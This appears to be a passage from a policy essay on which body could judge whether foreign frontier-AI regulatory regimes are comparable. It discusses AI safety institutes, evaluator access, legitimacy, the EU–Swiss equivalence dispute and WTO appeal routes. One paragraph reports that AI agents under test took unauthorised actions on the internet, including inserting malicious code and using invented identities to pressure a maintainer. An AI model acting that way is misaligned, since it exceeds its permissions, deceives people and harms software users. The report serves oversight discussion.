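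Money doesn't fully explain the pattern, because Canada also has no recorded model runs. Adan and colleagues caution that the reports may describe the leaders' work more fully than other members' work, and that Canada and Kenya may have chosen their roles. Still, if the Network had to judge a foreign regime in 2026, a few institutes would do most of the testing. Their governments would then have more influence over the verdict than one would expect from the membership list.

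Partnerships could spread the skills. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to exchange information regularly on what frontier models can do and how to test them, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) also covers work on interoperable standards that would "enable recognition" of good security practices, though recognition of a company's practices still falls short of recognition of a country's regime.

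Even the most experienced institute, UK AISI, makes serious mistakes. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet. One tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and invented identities to pressure the person in charge into approving it. *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) recounts that the institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it. The institute discovered and disclosed the incident itself, and set out to change its practices. A foreign developer asked to hand over an unreleased model might still want proof that those changes had worked.

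### Access by permission

An institute can test a published model without asking anyone, and most of the models in the joint tests were published. The most advanced models usually stay on their developers' servers. Wählisch notes that UK AISI can study them only if the companies cooperate, and that it cannot make a company strengthen its safeguards, delay a release or submit to another test. If the institute criticises a company too sharply, it could lose access next time. The company can mention the government's tests in its own report without disclosing the results.

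The American review of advanced models before release is voluntary too. The European Union has much stronger powers. Its AI Act lets the Commission, through the AI Office, evaluate general-purpose models, request access to them and their source code, and fine a developer that refuses. But the EU's code of practice calls for outside evaluators to get "appropriate" access without saying what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They found that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

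External tests also show little about how developers use powerful models internally, which they may do for months before release. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* argues for giving independent evaluators nearly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents, so that they could check how the developer monitors its own AI agents and what it allows those agents to do. Several chief executives promised such access in September 2026. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

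If that approach spreads, private organisations may come to know more than government institutes about how developers behave. An adjudicator could use their reports, but would need to know who paid for them and who controlled the text. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control. It also rules out evaluators that AI companies own or whose pay depends on their findings.

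Evaluators with better access would still have to work out what their results mean. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that outside access produces useful results. To judge comparability, evaluators would need evidence about the government as well as the company. For example, an evaluator inside a laboratory might find excellent safety practices that the national regulator had never asked about.

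### Testing a model and judging a country

An institute's skills help least with the first layer of evidence, the rules on paper. Lawyers would have to establish whether a regulator can act on a bad test result and whether a court would stop it. The institute's engineers could still explain whether a training-compute threshold would cover the newest models, or whether a duty to "test" demands anything difficult. For example, the EU's code requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and an engineer would notice if a foreign law had no such requirement.

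The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), for example, argues that recent US Supreme Court decisions have put new constraints on the independence and expertise of federal agencies. If so, an American regulator could keep the same staff and tests but be less able to resist political pressure, and no test of a model would reveal the change.

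Institutes could do more to assess a foreign regulator's capacity to enforce. They could ask its staff to repeat a test, explain an odd result or find an error planted in a developer's report. Lawyers and diplomats would struggle to set these exercises, which would show more about the regulator's technical skill than an organisation chart. But enforcement also involves inspecting companies, imposing penalties and defending those penalties in court. Most institutes have no experience of this because their governments have not given them the power to do it. Institutes would also often be assessing each other, since an institute is part of the regime under review.

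Institutes have the strongest claim to assess results, although a test cannot show whether a model behaves well because of the regime. To learn about the regime, an institute could repeat tests that developers had reported to their regulator and check whether the regulator had noticed any errors. It could also compare models released before and after a law took effect, though improvements in technology would make the law's effect hard to isolate.

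Institutes would also have to agree on which results matter. In Germany, which decided in June 2026 to create an institute, the industry association Bitkom wants it to focus on threats to national security and technological sovereignty. Wählisch contrasts this with the view of researchers who want it to cover privacy, employment and healthcare as well. An institute that took Bitkom's view could accept a regime that an institute with the broader view would refuse, even if both had the same test results.

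The other three candidates have different strengths:

| | Rules on paper | Capacity to enforce | Results in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Importing state** | Strong, though it tends to treat its own law as the standard | Good if it has an experienced AI regulator, but the reviewed state supplies much of the evidence | Good only if it has its own testers and access to foreign models |
| **Club secretariat** | Could become strong once it has hired lawyers and seen many regimes | Potentially the best, if it trains auditors as ICAO does | Weak if national regulators keep its staff away from models and secrets |
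| **Peer review** | Strong, because reviewers work with similar laws at home | Strong where enough countries have experienced regulators | Weak, since a short visit leaves no time to repeat tests |
| **AI safety institutes** | Weak without lawyers | Good on technical skill, weak on legal powers and enforcement | Strongest, if developers give access |

These ratings are judgments based on how each kind of body works elsewhere, since none has assessed a frontier AI regime. They also describe typical bodies, and the EU's AI Office is an unusual member of the Network because it helps enforce the AI Act as well as testing models. The EU could therefore combine regulators, lawyers and testers when judging a foreign regime. Britain could do something similar by putting UK AISI's engineers on a team with officials from other agencies, but smaller importing states would find that much harder.

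Institutes could fix part of the problem by hiring lawyers and former regulators, but an institute with a legal department, formal procedures and the power to exclude a country's products would in effect be a regulator. If ten institutes each did this, they would duplicate one another's work, and they could avoid that by sharing one department only if they were willing to create a secretariat.

### The case for a network

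The best argument for relying on institutes is that no single body could know enough. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) compares the institutes with the organisations that keep the internet running, none of which runs all of it. One develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names, and regional registries manage the numbers that identify connected devices.

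Komaitis wants AI institutes to develop the way internet security did. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the internet in 1988, specialists set up a coordination centre, but it did not become a global authority. Response teams multiplied in different countries and industries, and in 1990 they gained a forum for sharing what they knew. With AI, a researcher in Nairobi may notice dangers involving language or public services that an evaluator in Silicon Valley would miss. Kenya's fraud tasks in the joint test are a small example.

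Komaitis argues that for this to work, an evaluation in London should be comparable with one in Nairobi. That would require common standards, secure ways to share sensitive information, controlled access to models, and accreditation to show that an institute has the technical skill and security to handle frontier systems. The Network has started on the standards. Accreditation would help an adjudicator decide whose results to trust, and after the incident in July it would make sense to accredit established institutes as well as new ones.

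The comparison with the internet has limits, some of which Komaitis acknowledges. AI is far more concentrated, so an evaluator often needs one company's permission to do any work. Internet engineers can tell whether a standard works by checking whether machines that follow it can exchange data, but evaluators have no equally quick way to check whether a test predicts harm. The internet's organisations mostly help networks to connect, whereas a judgment on comparability may shut a country out. A network of institutes can share evidence without agreeing on what it means, but it would need a way to reach decisions before it could refuse a country.

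The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more centralised solution to part of the problem: a US federal clearinghouse, funded by industry fees, that would oversee and accredit private AI auditors. It would also assign auditors to developers, so companies could not choose their own. An importing state could then rely on one accreditation system instead of investigating every American auditor. However, the fees would be opt-in, so the companies most in need of an audit might stay out. The clearinghouse would also vouch only for the auditors, so a foreign adjudicator would still have to find out whether the US government acted on an unfavourable audit report.

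### What the Paris Declaration asks of the Network

In the Paris Declaration of November 2026, published on Government.nl, the signatories recognise the role the Network can play "in making evaluation methods and results more comparable" and more accessible to countries in different regions. They also agree to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold test results and testing tools.

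Comparable test results would let a government see how two models performed under the same conditions, but they would not establish that the models' home countries supervised developers equally well. The Declaration gives the Network no power to rule on either question and does not guarantee it access to models. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which lets a company that gives little access today continue to do so.

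Only four of the Network's ten members signed: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. The other signatories were Bahrain, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. Finland and the Netherlands are linked to the Network through the EU, but the EU itself did not sign, and neither did Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea or the United States. The Network's coordinator has therefore promised to publish results in the common format, but the United States, home to most of the leading developers, has not.

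## Whose verdict would be accepted, and who could bend it?

However good an adjudicator's tests are, a government that fails them will ask who gave the adjudicator the right to judge and look for signs that an interested party influenced the verdict. The four candidates differ in how well they could answer these challenges.

### Two grounds for accepting a verdict

People may accept a decision they dislike because they had a say in it, or because it serves them well. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) called these the input and output sides of democratic legitimacy, after Abraham Lincoln's government "by the people" and "for the people".

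Input and output legitimacy can conflict. Unanimous decisions have the strongest input legitimacy, since someone who agreed to a decision can hardly complain about it, but a group that must be unanimous may never decide anything useful. A majority can act more easily, but Scharpf argued that majority rule is legitimate only among people who feel they belong together. The United States and China don't have that relationship, so neither is likely to feel bound by a vote it lost.

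Scharpf also pointed out that a decision may be legitimate in the country that makes it and still harm people elsewhere who had no say. For example, the interest rates set by Germany's central bank could affect unemployment in France. Every comparability finding has this problem, because voters in an importing state can elect a government that promises strict AI rules, but people in the refused country can't vote there. The importing state can reply that it is only controlling its own market and that foreigners have no right to sell in it. That reply is weaker if the market is so large that the refused country has little choice but to rewrite its laws.

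The candidates have different claims on each side:

| | Who has a voice | Why its verdicts might be good |
|---|---|---|
| **Importing state** | Its own voters, but nobody in the reviewed state | Its people would suffer from a false acceptance |
| **Club secretariat** | Member governments, indirectly | It applies one standard to everyone |
| **Peer review** | Member governments, directly | Reviewers know how regulation works in practice |
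| **AI safety institutes** | Almost nobody outside the governments that run them | Their staff understand the models |

The institutes would have to rely almost entirely on good results, which are hard to demonstrate in AI safety. Wrongly accepting a regime might do no visible harm for years, and nobody can observe a disaster that a correct refusal prevented. A new secretariat would have the same difficulty until it built a record.

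Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, added a third ground, "throughput", which covers how accountable, transparent and open to consultation an institution's decision-making is. An adjudicator could offer this from its first day. Fair procedure probably can't make up for bad verdicts or for giving those affected no say, but secrecy could discredit even a sound verdict.

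### Who is inside today's bodies

China is not a member of the Network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that the US institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), takes part to further technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". It adds that CAISI "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests", as well as for rigorous measurement.

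Government agencies usually defend national interests abroad, which does little harm while the Network only writes advice on testing. But if the Network ruled against China's regime, Beijing could cite those interests as evidence of bias. A European government could do the same if the Network rejected rules that American companies disliked.

A body that included both the United States and China would be more widely accepted but harder to create. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving further apart. A club might still work without China, because its members could decide which models to admit to their own markets, but it would be unlikely to persuade China that its verdicts were fair.

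Countries without frontier developers complain instead that they use the models and suffer when the models fail, but have had little part in writing the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados made this point on behalf of small states at an AI safety summit that her country and the UN co-hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Secretary-General António Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had never before joined a discussion on AI, according to the UN report in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He argued that countries exposed to the technology should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

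IDinsight's *Governing AI* (2026) describes the stakes as whether a country is a "standards-recipient", which certifies compliance with criteria from elsewhere, or a "standards-shaper", which defines good performance for its own public services. A club that assessed only catastrophic risk could miss problems that matter greatly to such countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported just before the summit that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A regime might therefore deserve a good verdict from Britain and a worse one from Kenya.

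Mottley also wanted buyers to be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency, as a condition of the sale. This power could make it easier for a small state to accept someone else's comparability finding, because the state could still act if the finding proved wrong.

### What the Barbados summit added

Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. The framework would include common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (谭, 2026) reported that Guterres also called for comparable evaluations and shared terminology but said no single model of risk management would suit every country. If countries keep different rules, somebody will still have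 to compare them, and the summit did not decide who should do this.

Its final document, the Bridgetown Call to Action, mainly urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, which might let a country like Kenya run tests it now has to leave to others.

In a video message, French president Emmanuel Macron came closer to the idea of a club. He argued that market access should be conditional on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by then. A signature is easy to check and needs no adjudicator, but it doesn't prove that a company has kept its promises or that any government has checked whether it has.

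The UN can claim the widest membership, and its members' interest in AI has grown quickly. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reported that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the 2026 General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The UN is weaker at producing results, because so many governments have to agree. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the chairs of the July dialogue reported continuing disagreement about the "institutional forms of AI governance". The next dialogue is in May 2027, after Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to take the framework further.

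### When foreign policy decides: the Swiss stock exchange

An importing state can use a comparability finding as leverage in an unrelated negotiation. The EU did this in 2019 with its finding on the Swiss stock exchange.

Since January 2018, EU law has restricted where European investment firms may trade shares. At first, if a share traded regularly in the EU, they had to use an EU trading venue or a foreign one whose rules the European Commission had found equivalent to its own. The Commission had to check that the foreign country met four conditions:

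- it authorised its exchanges and supervised them effectively
- the exchanges had clear rules for admitting shares
- listed companies regularly published information for investors
- the law prevented insider dealing and market manipulation

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2017/2441* (2017) recognised Swiss exchanges as equivalent, but only for a year. Eight days earlier the Commission had recognised exchanges in the United States, Hong Kong and Australia. Mondo Visione's *European Commission Adopts Equivalence Decision On Swiss Share Trading Venues* (2017) reproduces the press release, which gave two reasons for treating Switzerland differently. Swiss shares were traded much more widely in the EU, so a problem in Switzerland would do more damage to the EU. Switzerland also had far closer commercial ties with the EU, which required "a special framework". Valdis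 Dombrovskis, the commissioner responsible, said that an extension would depend on "sufficient progress" towards that framework.

The framework was a treaty that the two sides had been negotiating since 2014. It would have governed how they interpreted and updated roughly 120 existing agreements, according to Bruegel's *The consequences of Switzerland's lost equivalence status* (2019). In December 2018, with a draft complete but unsigned, the European Commission (2018) renewed its approval for six months. It again concluded that Switzerland met all four conditions, but said the approval should expire on 30 June 2019 in light of progress on the treaty.

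By June the Swiss government wanted clarifications about wage protection, state aid and the rights of EU citizens in Switzerland, none of which concerned stock exchange supervision. The Commission was willing to clarify the text but not to renegotiate it. On 18 June it judged progress "insufficient", as Agence Europe's *Commission refuses to extend equivalence for Swiss stock exchange at present* reported, and the approval lapsed at the end of the month.

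Switzerland had prepared a countermeasure, and from 1 July it banned EU venues from trading Swiss shares. Because those shares no longer traded in the EU, the EU's restriction no longer covered them, and European firms could keep buying them in Switzerland. Bruegel found little effect on Swiss trading in the first weeks. The Swiss exchange's share of trading in Swiss stocks rose from 70 to nearly 100 percent, its president said in Swissinfo's *Swiss stock exchange benefited from EU ban, says SIX president*. But Swiss companies could no longer list in both markets, and cross-border takeovers became harder, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *Suspension of equivalence by the EU Commission in 2019*.

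### The EU's defence, and how the dispute ended

The Swiss business federation economiesuisse called the impending lapse "a political measure" in *(A harmful escalation) should be avoided*. Four weeks after the lapse, the European Commission defended its general approach in *Equivalence in the area of financial services* (2019), which described equivalence as "a unilateral and discretionary act of the EU". Officials assess foreign rules against criteria in EU law, but the Commission also considers sanctions, money laundering, tax and "other relevant external policy priorities". It argued that these factors also indicate how much risk a country poses.

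Some of this is reasonable. A country that tolerated money laundering could endanger investors even if its stock exchange rules were good. The Commission had also announced its condition eighteen months in advance, and a treaty that kept Swiss law aligned with EU law might have made future approvals more secure. But one of the disputes was about how many days' notice European companies had to give before sending workers to Switzerland, which has no obvious connection with stock exchange rules.

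Britain had followed the same trading rule as an EU member, but it made the opposite decision in February 2021, soon after the post-Brexit transition ended, and recognised Swiss regulation as equivalent. Switzerland then lifted its restrictions on British venues, according to the Swiss finance ministry's *Measure to protect Swiss stock exchange infrastructure* (SIF, 2025). Britain's decision may have been no less political, since London stood to regain trade in Swiss shares, but it is hard to attribute the different outcomes to Swiss supervision.

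The EU and Switzerland eventually worked around the problem without a new finding. In March 2024 the EU narrowed its trading rule so that it no longer covered most Swiss shares, and Switzerland lifted its ban on 1 May 2025. Formal recognition remained unresolved. Without it, European firms still could not trade European shares on the Swiss exchange, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss End EU Stock Market Restrictions as Relations Improve*.

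The wider relationship now depends on a new package of treaties. Switzerland's upper house backed the package in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). The European Parliament approved it by 584 votes to 13 in November, as *Bilaterale Verträge mit Schweiz erhalten breite Unterstützung vom EU-Parlament* (2026) reported.

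The Commission could bargain by making the approval short and attaching a condition to its renewal, without having to falsify its technical assessment. An expiry date can protect people from an outdated approval, but it also gives the adjudicator a regular opportunity to bargain. An importing state could find another country's AI rules comparable for six months and then make renewal depend on a trade concession.

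The importing state is the most exposed of the four candidates to this kind of capture, because the government that gives the verdict also conducts trade and foreign policy. It would probably be most tempted to use a finding against a middle-sized country, since the United States could retaliate by withholding its models and few other countries would have such an effective response.

### Pressure from powerful members

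A club secretariat has no trade policy of its own, but the club's members do. Peer review is the most exposed to powerful members because the governments themselves examine the country, debate the report and adopt it. Even without threats, other governments may be cautious about criticising a powerful member because they know that they rely on it for models, chips or military protection, and that it may later take part in their own reviews. Critics of FATF have long suspected that large financial centres benefit from this kind of caution.

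A secretariat's staff would offer some protection against political pressure, since their job is to resist it, but a government could still try to influence them through the budget, appointments or the board. Institutes deciding together through the Network would have less protection because they are government bodies. A minister who disliked a verdict could put pressure on an institute's director or cut the institute's funding.

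### Pressure from AI developers

Developers can influence a verdict through the evidence, staff and access that an adjudicator needs. AI safety institutes are the most exposed because they depend on developers for all three. An institute that hopes to test a company's next model has a reason to judge the current one leniently. Institutes also recruit from a small group of specialists, many of whom have worked for developers or may want to.

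CAISI, for example, works closely with industry. NIST describes its measurement work as taking place "in close concert with industry", and CAISI's tasks include helping companies develop voluntary standards. Testers need that cooperation to understand the models. But an institute that had helped write voluntary standards might be too ready to accept a foreign regime built on them, and too sceptical of one built on binding law.

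IDinsight warns that an evaluator who merely repeats a vendor's claims is worse than none, because officials then trust those claims more than they should. The warning is about governments buying AI for public services, but it applies equally to comparability findings. If an adjudicator approved a country based on developers' own test results, other governments might stop asking questions.

Developers can also influence the reviewed state long before an adjudicator examines it. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation and so had reason to cater to them further, while the harm fell on other EU countries. Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives. If a country courted AI developers in the same way, its regulator might send the adjudicator lenient reports about them, and even an honest adjudicator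 could falsely accept the country's regime. All four candidates are vulnerable to this because they all need evidence from the reviewed state.

Lancieri and colleagues built a theoretical model and illustrated it with earlier cases from competition policy, privacy, copyright and cloud computing. They explain how capture can happen in AI, but not how often it does. Developers don't always want lax verdicts, since falsely refusing to recognize a foreign regime could remove a company's main competitor from the market.

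### Would the usual safeguards work?

The Commission said openly that the treaty mattered, so publishing its reasons did not protect Switzerland. But anyone could see from those reasons that Switzerland had met the technical conditions, which made the decision easier to criticise. The Commission has since begun publishing most draft equivalence decisions for 30 days of public comment. A body judging AI safety regimes could go further by publishing its technical assessment before any minister decided how to respond. A minister who overruled the assessment would then have to explain why.

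A closed list of permitted reasons for refusal would offer stronger protection. If the law allowed refusal only for weaknesses in the AI safety regime, a government that wanted a trade concession would have to use some other threat. But the list would mean little unless a refused country could get it enforced, and governments might resist giving up so much discretion, especially on national security.

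Conflict-of-interest rules usually apply to individuals. They could stop an official from judging a regime while owning shares in a company it regulates, or from taking a job at one immediately afterwards. They would not have helped Switzerland, because the conflict came from the Commission's own duties, which had it judging the stock exchange while negotiating the treaty. An importing state could reduce that problem by giving the assessment to an agency with no part in trade talks. Strict rules for individuals would exclude some of the few people who understand frontier models, so an adjudicator might let them give evidence but not vote.

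Secure funding would make a secretariat less dependent on its richest members and an institute less dependent on its minister. It would do less to protect an institute from pressure by developers, whose main hold over it is access to their models. An institute with a guaranteed budget could still lose that access after a harsh report unless the law required developers to provide it. Donated equipment could create a new dependence. The participants in Bridgetown wanted businesses to help provide the shared regional chips, and if AI developers donated some, the countries using those chips might hesitate to criticise the donors' models.

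A mixed panel could bring together regulators, engineers and lawyers from several countries, including some without frontier developers. Its members would need different interests as well as different nationalities. Twenty-seven EU governments supported the one-year limit on Switzerland's approval, and a committee of their representatives also backed the six-month renewal. They had little reason to object, since they all belonged to the bloc that wanted the treaty.

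A panel with a member from Kenya or Barbados would give a voice to users of AI, very few of whom have one in the Network. But these countries depend on American and Chinese models, so their experts would need fixed terms and protection from dismissal by their own governments. If the panel included both American and Chinese experts, a verdict they agreed on would be more credible. Either could block a verdict if the panel required unanimity, while under majority rule the losing side's government might reject the result. The panel could avoid some of that conflict by ruling only on facts, such as whether a regulator had repeated a developer's tests, and by publishing any dissent alongside its findings.

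## How could a refused country or company appeal?

Even a well-chosen panel will sometimes misjudge a country, and that country's government will want someone else to review the decision. The value of an appeal depends on who may bring it, who hears it, which mistakes count as grounds, and whether the market stays open during the appeal. In the 1990s, American officials judged foreign programmes for protecting sea turtles and offered refused countries no appeal. The dispute that followed is still the best guide to the procedure that international trade law requires.

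### Shrimp and sea turtles

Shrimp nets can trap and drown sea turtles. The United States makes its own trawlers use turtle excluder devices, which let the turtles escape. A US law known as Section 609 bans shrimp imports from countries without a comparable programme. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the WTO's highest tribunal, the Appellate Body, ruled on the case in October 1998.

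The Appellate Body accepted that protecting turtles was a legitimate reason to restrict trade, but objected to how officials had applied the law. Congress had asked for a "comparable" programme, which left room for other methods, but officials only checked whether a country required the same devices as the United States. They did not consider its other measures to protect turtles or whether the American method suited its waters. They also excluded shrimp caught with the approved devices if it came from an uncertified country, which was hard to reconcile with the aim of saving turtles.

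The United States had also treated exporters unequally. It had negotiated a regional treaty with countries in the Americas, but had made no serious effort to negotiate with the four complainants before imposing the ban. It gave fourteen countries in and around the Caribbean three years to adapt and more technical help, while other countries had four months because an American court had ordered the State Department to apply the ban worldwide by May 1996. The Appellate Body held that the court order did not excuse the unequal treatment, because a state is responsible for the acts of its courts as well as its executive.

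The Appellate Body called the process "singularly informal and casual". An applicant had no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the arguments against it. Officials did not give written reasons or notify refused governments, which had to notice that their country was missing from a published list. Applicants could not seek a review or appeal.

The United States kept the ban but rewrote its guidelines. A country could now qualify without the devices if it proved that its own programme was comparably effective, and officials had to consider differences in fishing conditions. Malaysia complained again, arguing that the United States was still imposing its own standards unilaterally. In 2001 the Appellate Body rejected the complaint, holding that a test of comparable effectiveness gave exporting countries enough freedom to choose their own methods. The United States had to negotiate seriously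 and in good faith, but it didn't have to reach an agreement, because requiring one would have let any country in the talks veto the measure by refusing to sign.

### What an AI adjudicator would inherit

Both rulings interpret the treaty on trade in goods, and no tribunal has applied them to AI. But an importing state that wanted its findings to survive a similar challenge should:

- tell the reviewed state what the case against it is, and let it respond before the decision
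- ask whether the foreign rules work in their own setting, even if they look nothing like its own
- give written reasons for acceptances as well as refusals
- let someone other than the original officials review the decision
- offer all affected countries comparable negotiations, transition periods and technical help

Comparable effectiveness is harder to establish for AI than for fishing, where observers can count the turtles in a net. Suppose an importing state requires audits of frontier developers, and a refused country replies that its strict liability law makes developers just as careful. Neither side could prove its case with accident statistics. A tribunal could check whether officials had taken the argument seriously, but probably not whether they were right.

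A model from a careful developer in a badly regulated country is like the shrimp caught with approved devices. A club that banned all AI from uncertified countries would repeat the American mistake. It could avoid this by letting individual developers qualify under the importing state's own rules.

### If AI is a service

A customer who uses a foreign model over the internet is most naturally buying a service, though a model that the customer downloads is harder to classify. A dispute would therefore probably fall under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS). This treaty normally forbids a WTO member to treat one member's suppliers worse than another's, which seems to rule out a club. But Article VII, on recognition, appears to let a member recognise the standards of some countries and not others, provided it does not abuse that freedom, according to Cantore, in *How Does it Feel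 to Be on Your Own?*

Article VII also requires a state that recognises others through an agreement to give interested outsiders an adequate chance to negotiate to join it, or to negotiate a comparable one. A state that grants recognition on its own must let other members show that they deserve it too. Neither may use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade. An AI club could therefore be selective, but it could not easily defend refusing to consider an outsider. It is uncertain how far these rules would apply, because the article concerns licences, certificates and other qualifications of service suppliers, and a comparability finding is a judgment about a whole country's supervision.

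A state that broke the ordinary rules could rely on the exception in Article XIV for protecting life and health. The *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* subjects this exception to the same kind of condition against arbitrary discrimination that applied in the shrimp dispute.

The security exception in Article XIV bis has no such condition. In certain circumstances, including war and other emergencies in international relations, it lets a state take action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security. It also lets the state withhold information. WTO panels have rejected some governments' argument that nobody else may question a state's decision to use the exception. In 2019 a panel on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian trade held that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 panels ruled that the United States could not use the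 equivalent exception for goods to justify its steel and aluminium tariffs, but the United States did not accept the rulings.

On that reasoning, a general fear of foreign AI might not qualify as an emergency, while evidence that a hostile government was using a model to attack power stations might. But a government that invokes security can keep its market closed while the case is under way.

### Appeals into the void

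The Appellate Body has not functioned since 2019 because the United States has opposed new appointments, as Seun explains in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*. On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 members. The United States again refused, arguing that the Appellate Body had created rights and obligations not in the treaties, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

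Governments can still take a complaint to a panel, the WTO's first level of judgment. But the loser can stop the panel's report from becoming binding by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has nobody to hear the case. In October, WTO members discussed making panel reports final.

Some governments have agreed on a substitute for the WTO's Appellate Body in disputes among themselves. Under this Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, arbitrators hear the appeal and give a binding ruling. The arrangement had produced its first award by the time Pauwelyn (2023) described how it works in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)*. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain out of action for years and hope the arrangement will eventually cover all WTO members.

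Global Affairs Canada's *Joint statement by WTO Members participating in the MPIA* (2026) lists 34 participants in the WTO's interim appeal arrangement, counting the EU as one. They include China, Japan, Britain and Singapore, but not the United States, India or South Korea. If the EU refused to recognise China's AI regime, China could therefore pursue the case to a binding decision. If the EU refused the American regime and lost before a panel, it could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case. The United States could do the same if it refused the EU's regime and lost.

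Only governments can bring WTO complaints, so a refused developer would have to persuade its own government to act. The disputed measure stays in place during the case, and a successful complainant normally gets no compensation for past losses. The four governments that brought the shrimp dispute asked for consultations on 8 October 1996, and the Appellate Body signed its report exactly two years later. The argument about whether the United States had complied lasted until 2001. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time.

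### Suing in the importing state

Domestic courts can be much quicker, and companies can use them. After the US government refused swimming crab from four Asian countries in September 2025, importers and a restaurant industry group sued on 9 October. Three weeks later, a settlement postponed the ban while officials reconsidered, as the US Court of International Trade's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. Lutnick* (2026) recounts. Of the four countries, only the Philippines was refused again, because it lacked adequate reporting and monitoring of injured and dead animals, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Notice of Reconsideration of Comparability Findings for Swimming Crab Fisheries* (2026).

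Environmental groups objected to the settlement. They pointed out that the agency's regulations keep a ban in force during reconsideration, and argued that the government had broken an earlier promise to them. The court never decided whether they were right, because the new findings had ended the dispute before it ruled.

The challengers in that case were customers of the refused fisheries. In AI, a bank or hospital that had built its software around a foreign model could likewise challenge a refusal. It could show the court a direct loss, and officials could not easily dismiss its complaint as foreign lobbying. But such customers would have a strong interest in keeping the model available, whether or not it was safe.

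### Appeals against approval

People who think an adjudicator has accepted a weak regime need a right of appeal too. In privacy law, complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems led the EU's Court of Justice to strike down two findings in favour of the United States. The court struck down Safe Harbor in 2015, after it had been in force for fifteen years, and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. It did so both times because American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress, according to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025).

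Schrems complained to Ireland's privacy regulator about Facebook's data transfers rather than asking the EU Court of Justice directly to annul the findings, and the Irish courts referred the question to that court. This route lets people challenge a finding without first proving that it concerns them more than anyone else.

Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, challenged the third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, directly in the General Court, the EU's lower court. He sits on the board of the French privacy regulator but sued in a personal capacity, according to Allioui (2025), in *The General Court of the European Union upholds the Data Privacy Framework*. The court dismissed the case in September 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Transatlantic data transfers* reports that the court ruled that the framework met EU standards, without deciding whether Latombe was entitled to sue.

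Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Latombe filed appeal against General Court dismissal*. In the appeal, published on EUR-Lex, he asks that court to annul the Commission's finding or send the case back. EU appeals do not normally suspend a decision, so companies can keep using the framework while the appeal is pending. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, called the framework politically fragile and vulnerable to shifts in Washington. The General Court had assessed American protection as it stood in July 2023, when the Commission adopted its finding. Judging a regime as of the date of the finding would be a serious weakness in AI, where the regime could change completely before the judgment.

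American courts have heard a series of challenges to the approval of New Zealand fisheries that threaten the Māui dolphin. The conservation group Sea Shepherd asked for an import ban in 2019 and went to court after officials refused. In November 2022, the US Court of International Trade temporarily banned imports of several kinds of fish from two fisheries. The US government issued a new finding in New Zealand's favour in January 2024. The court lifted the ban that April without deciding whether the new finding was any better (US Court of International Trade, 2024).

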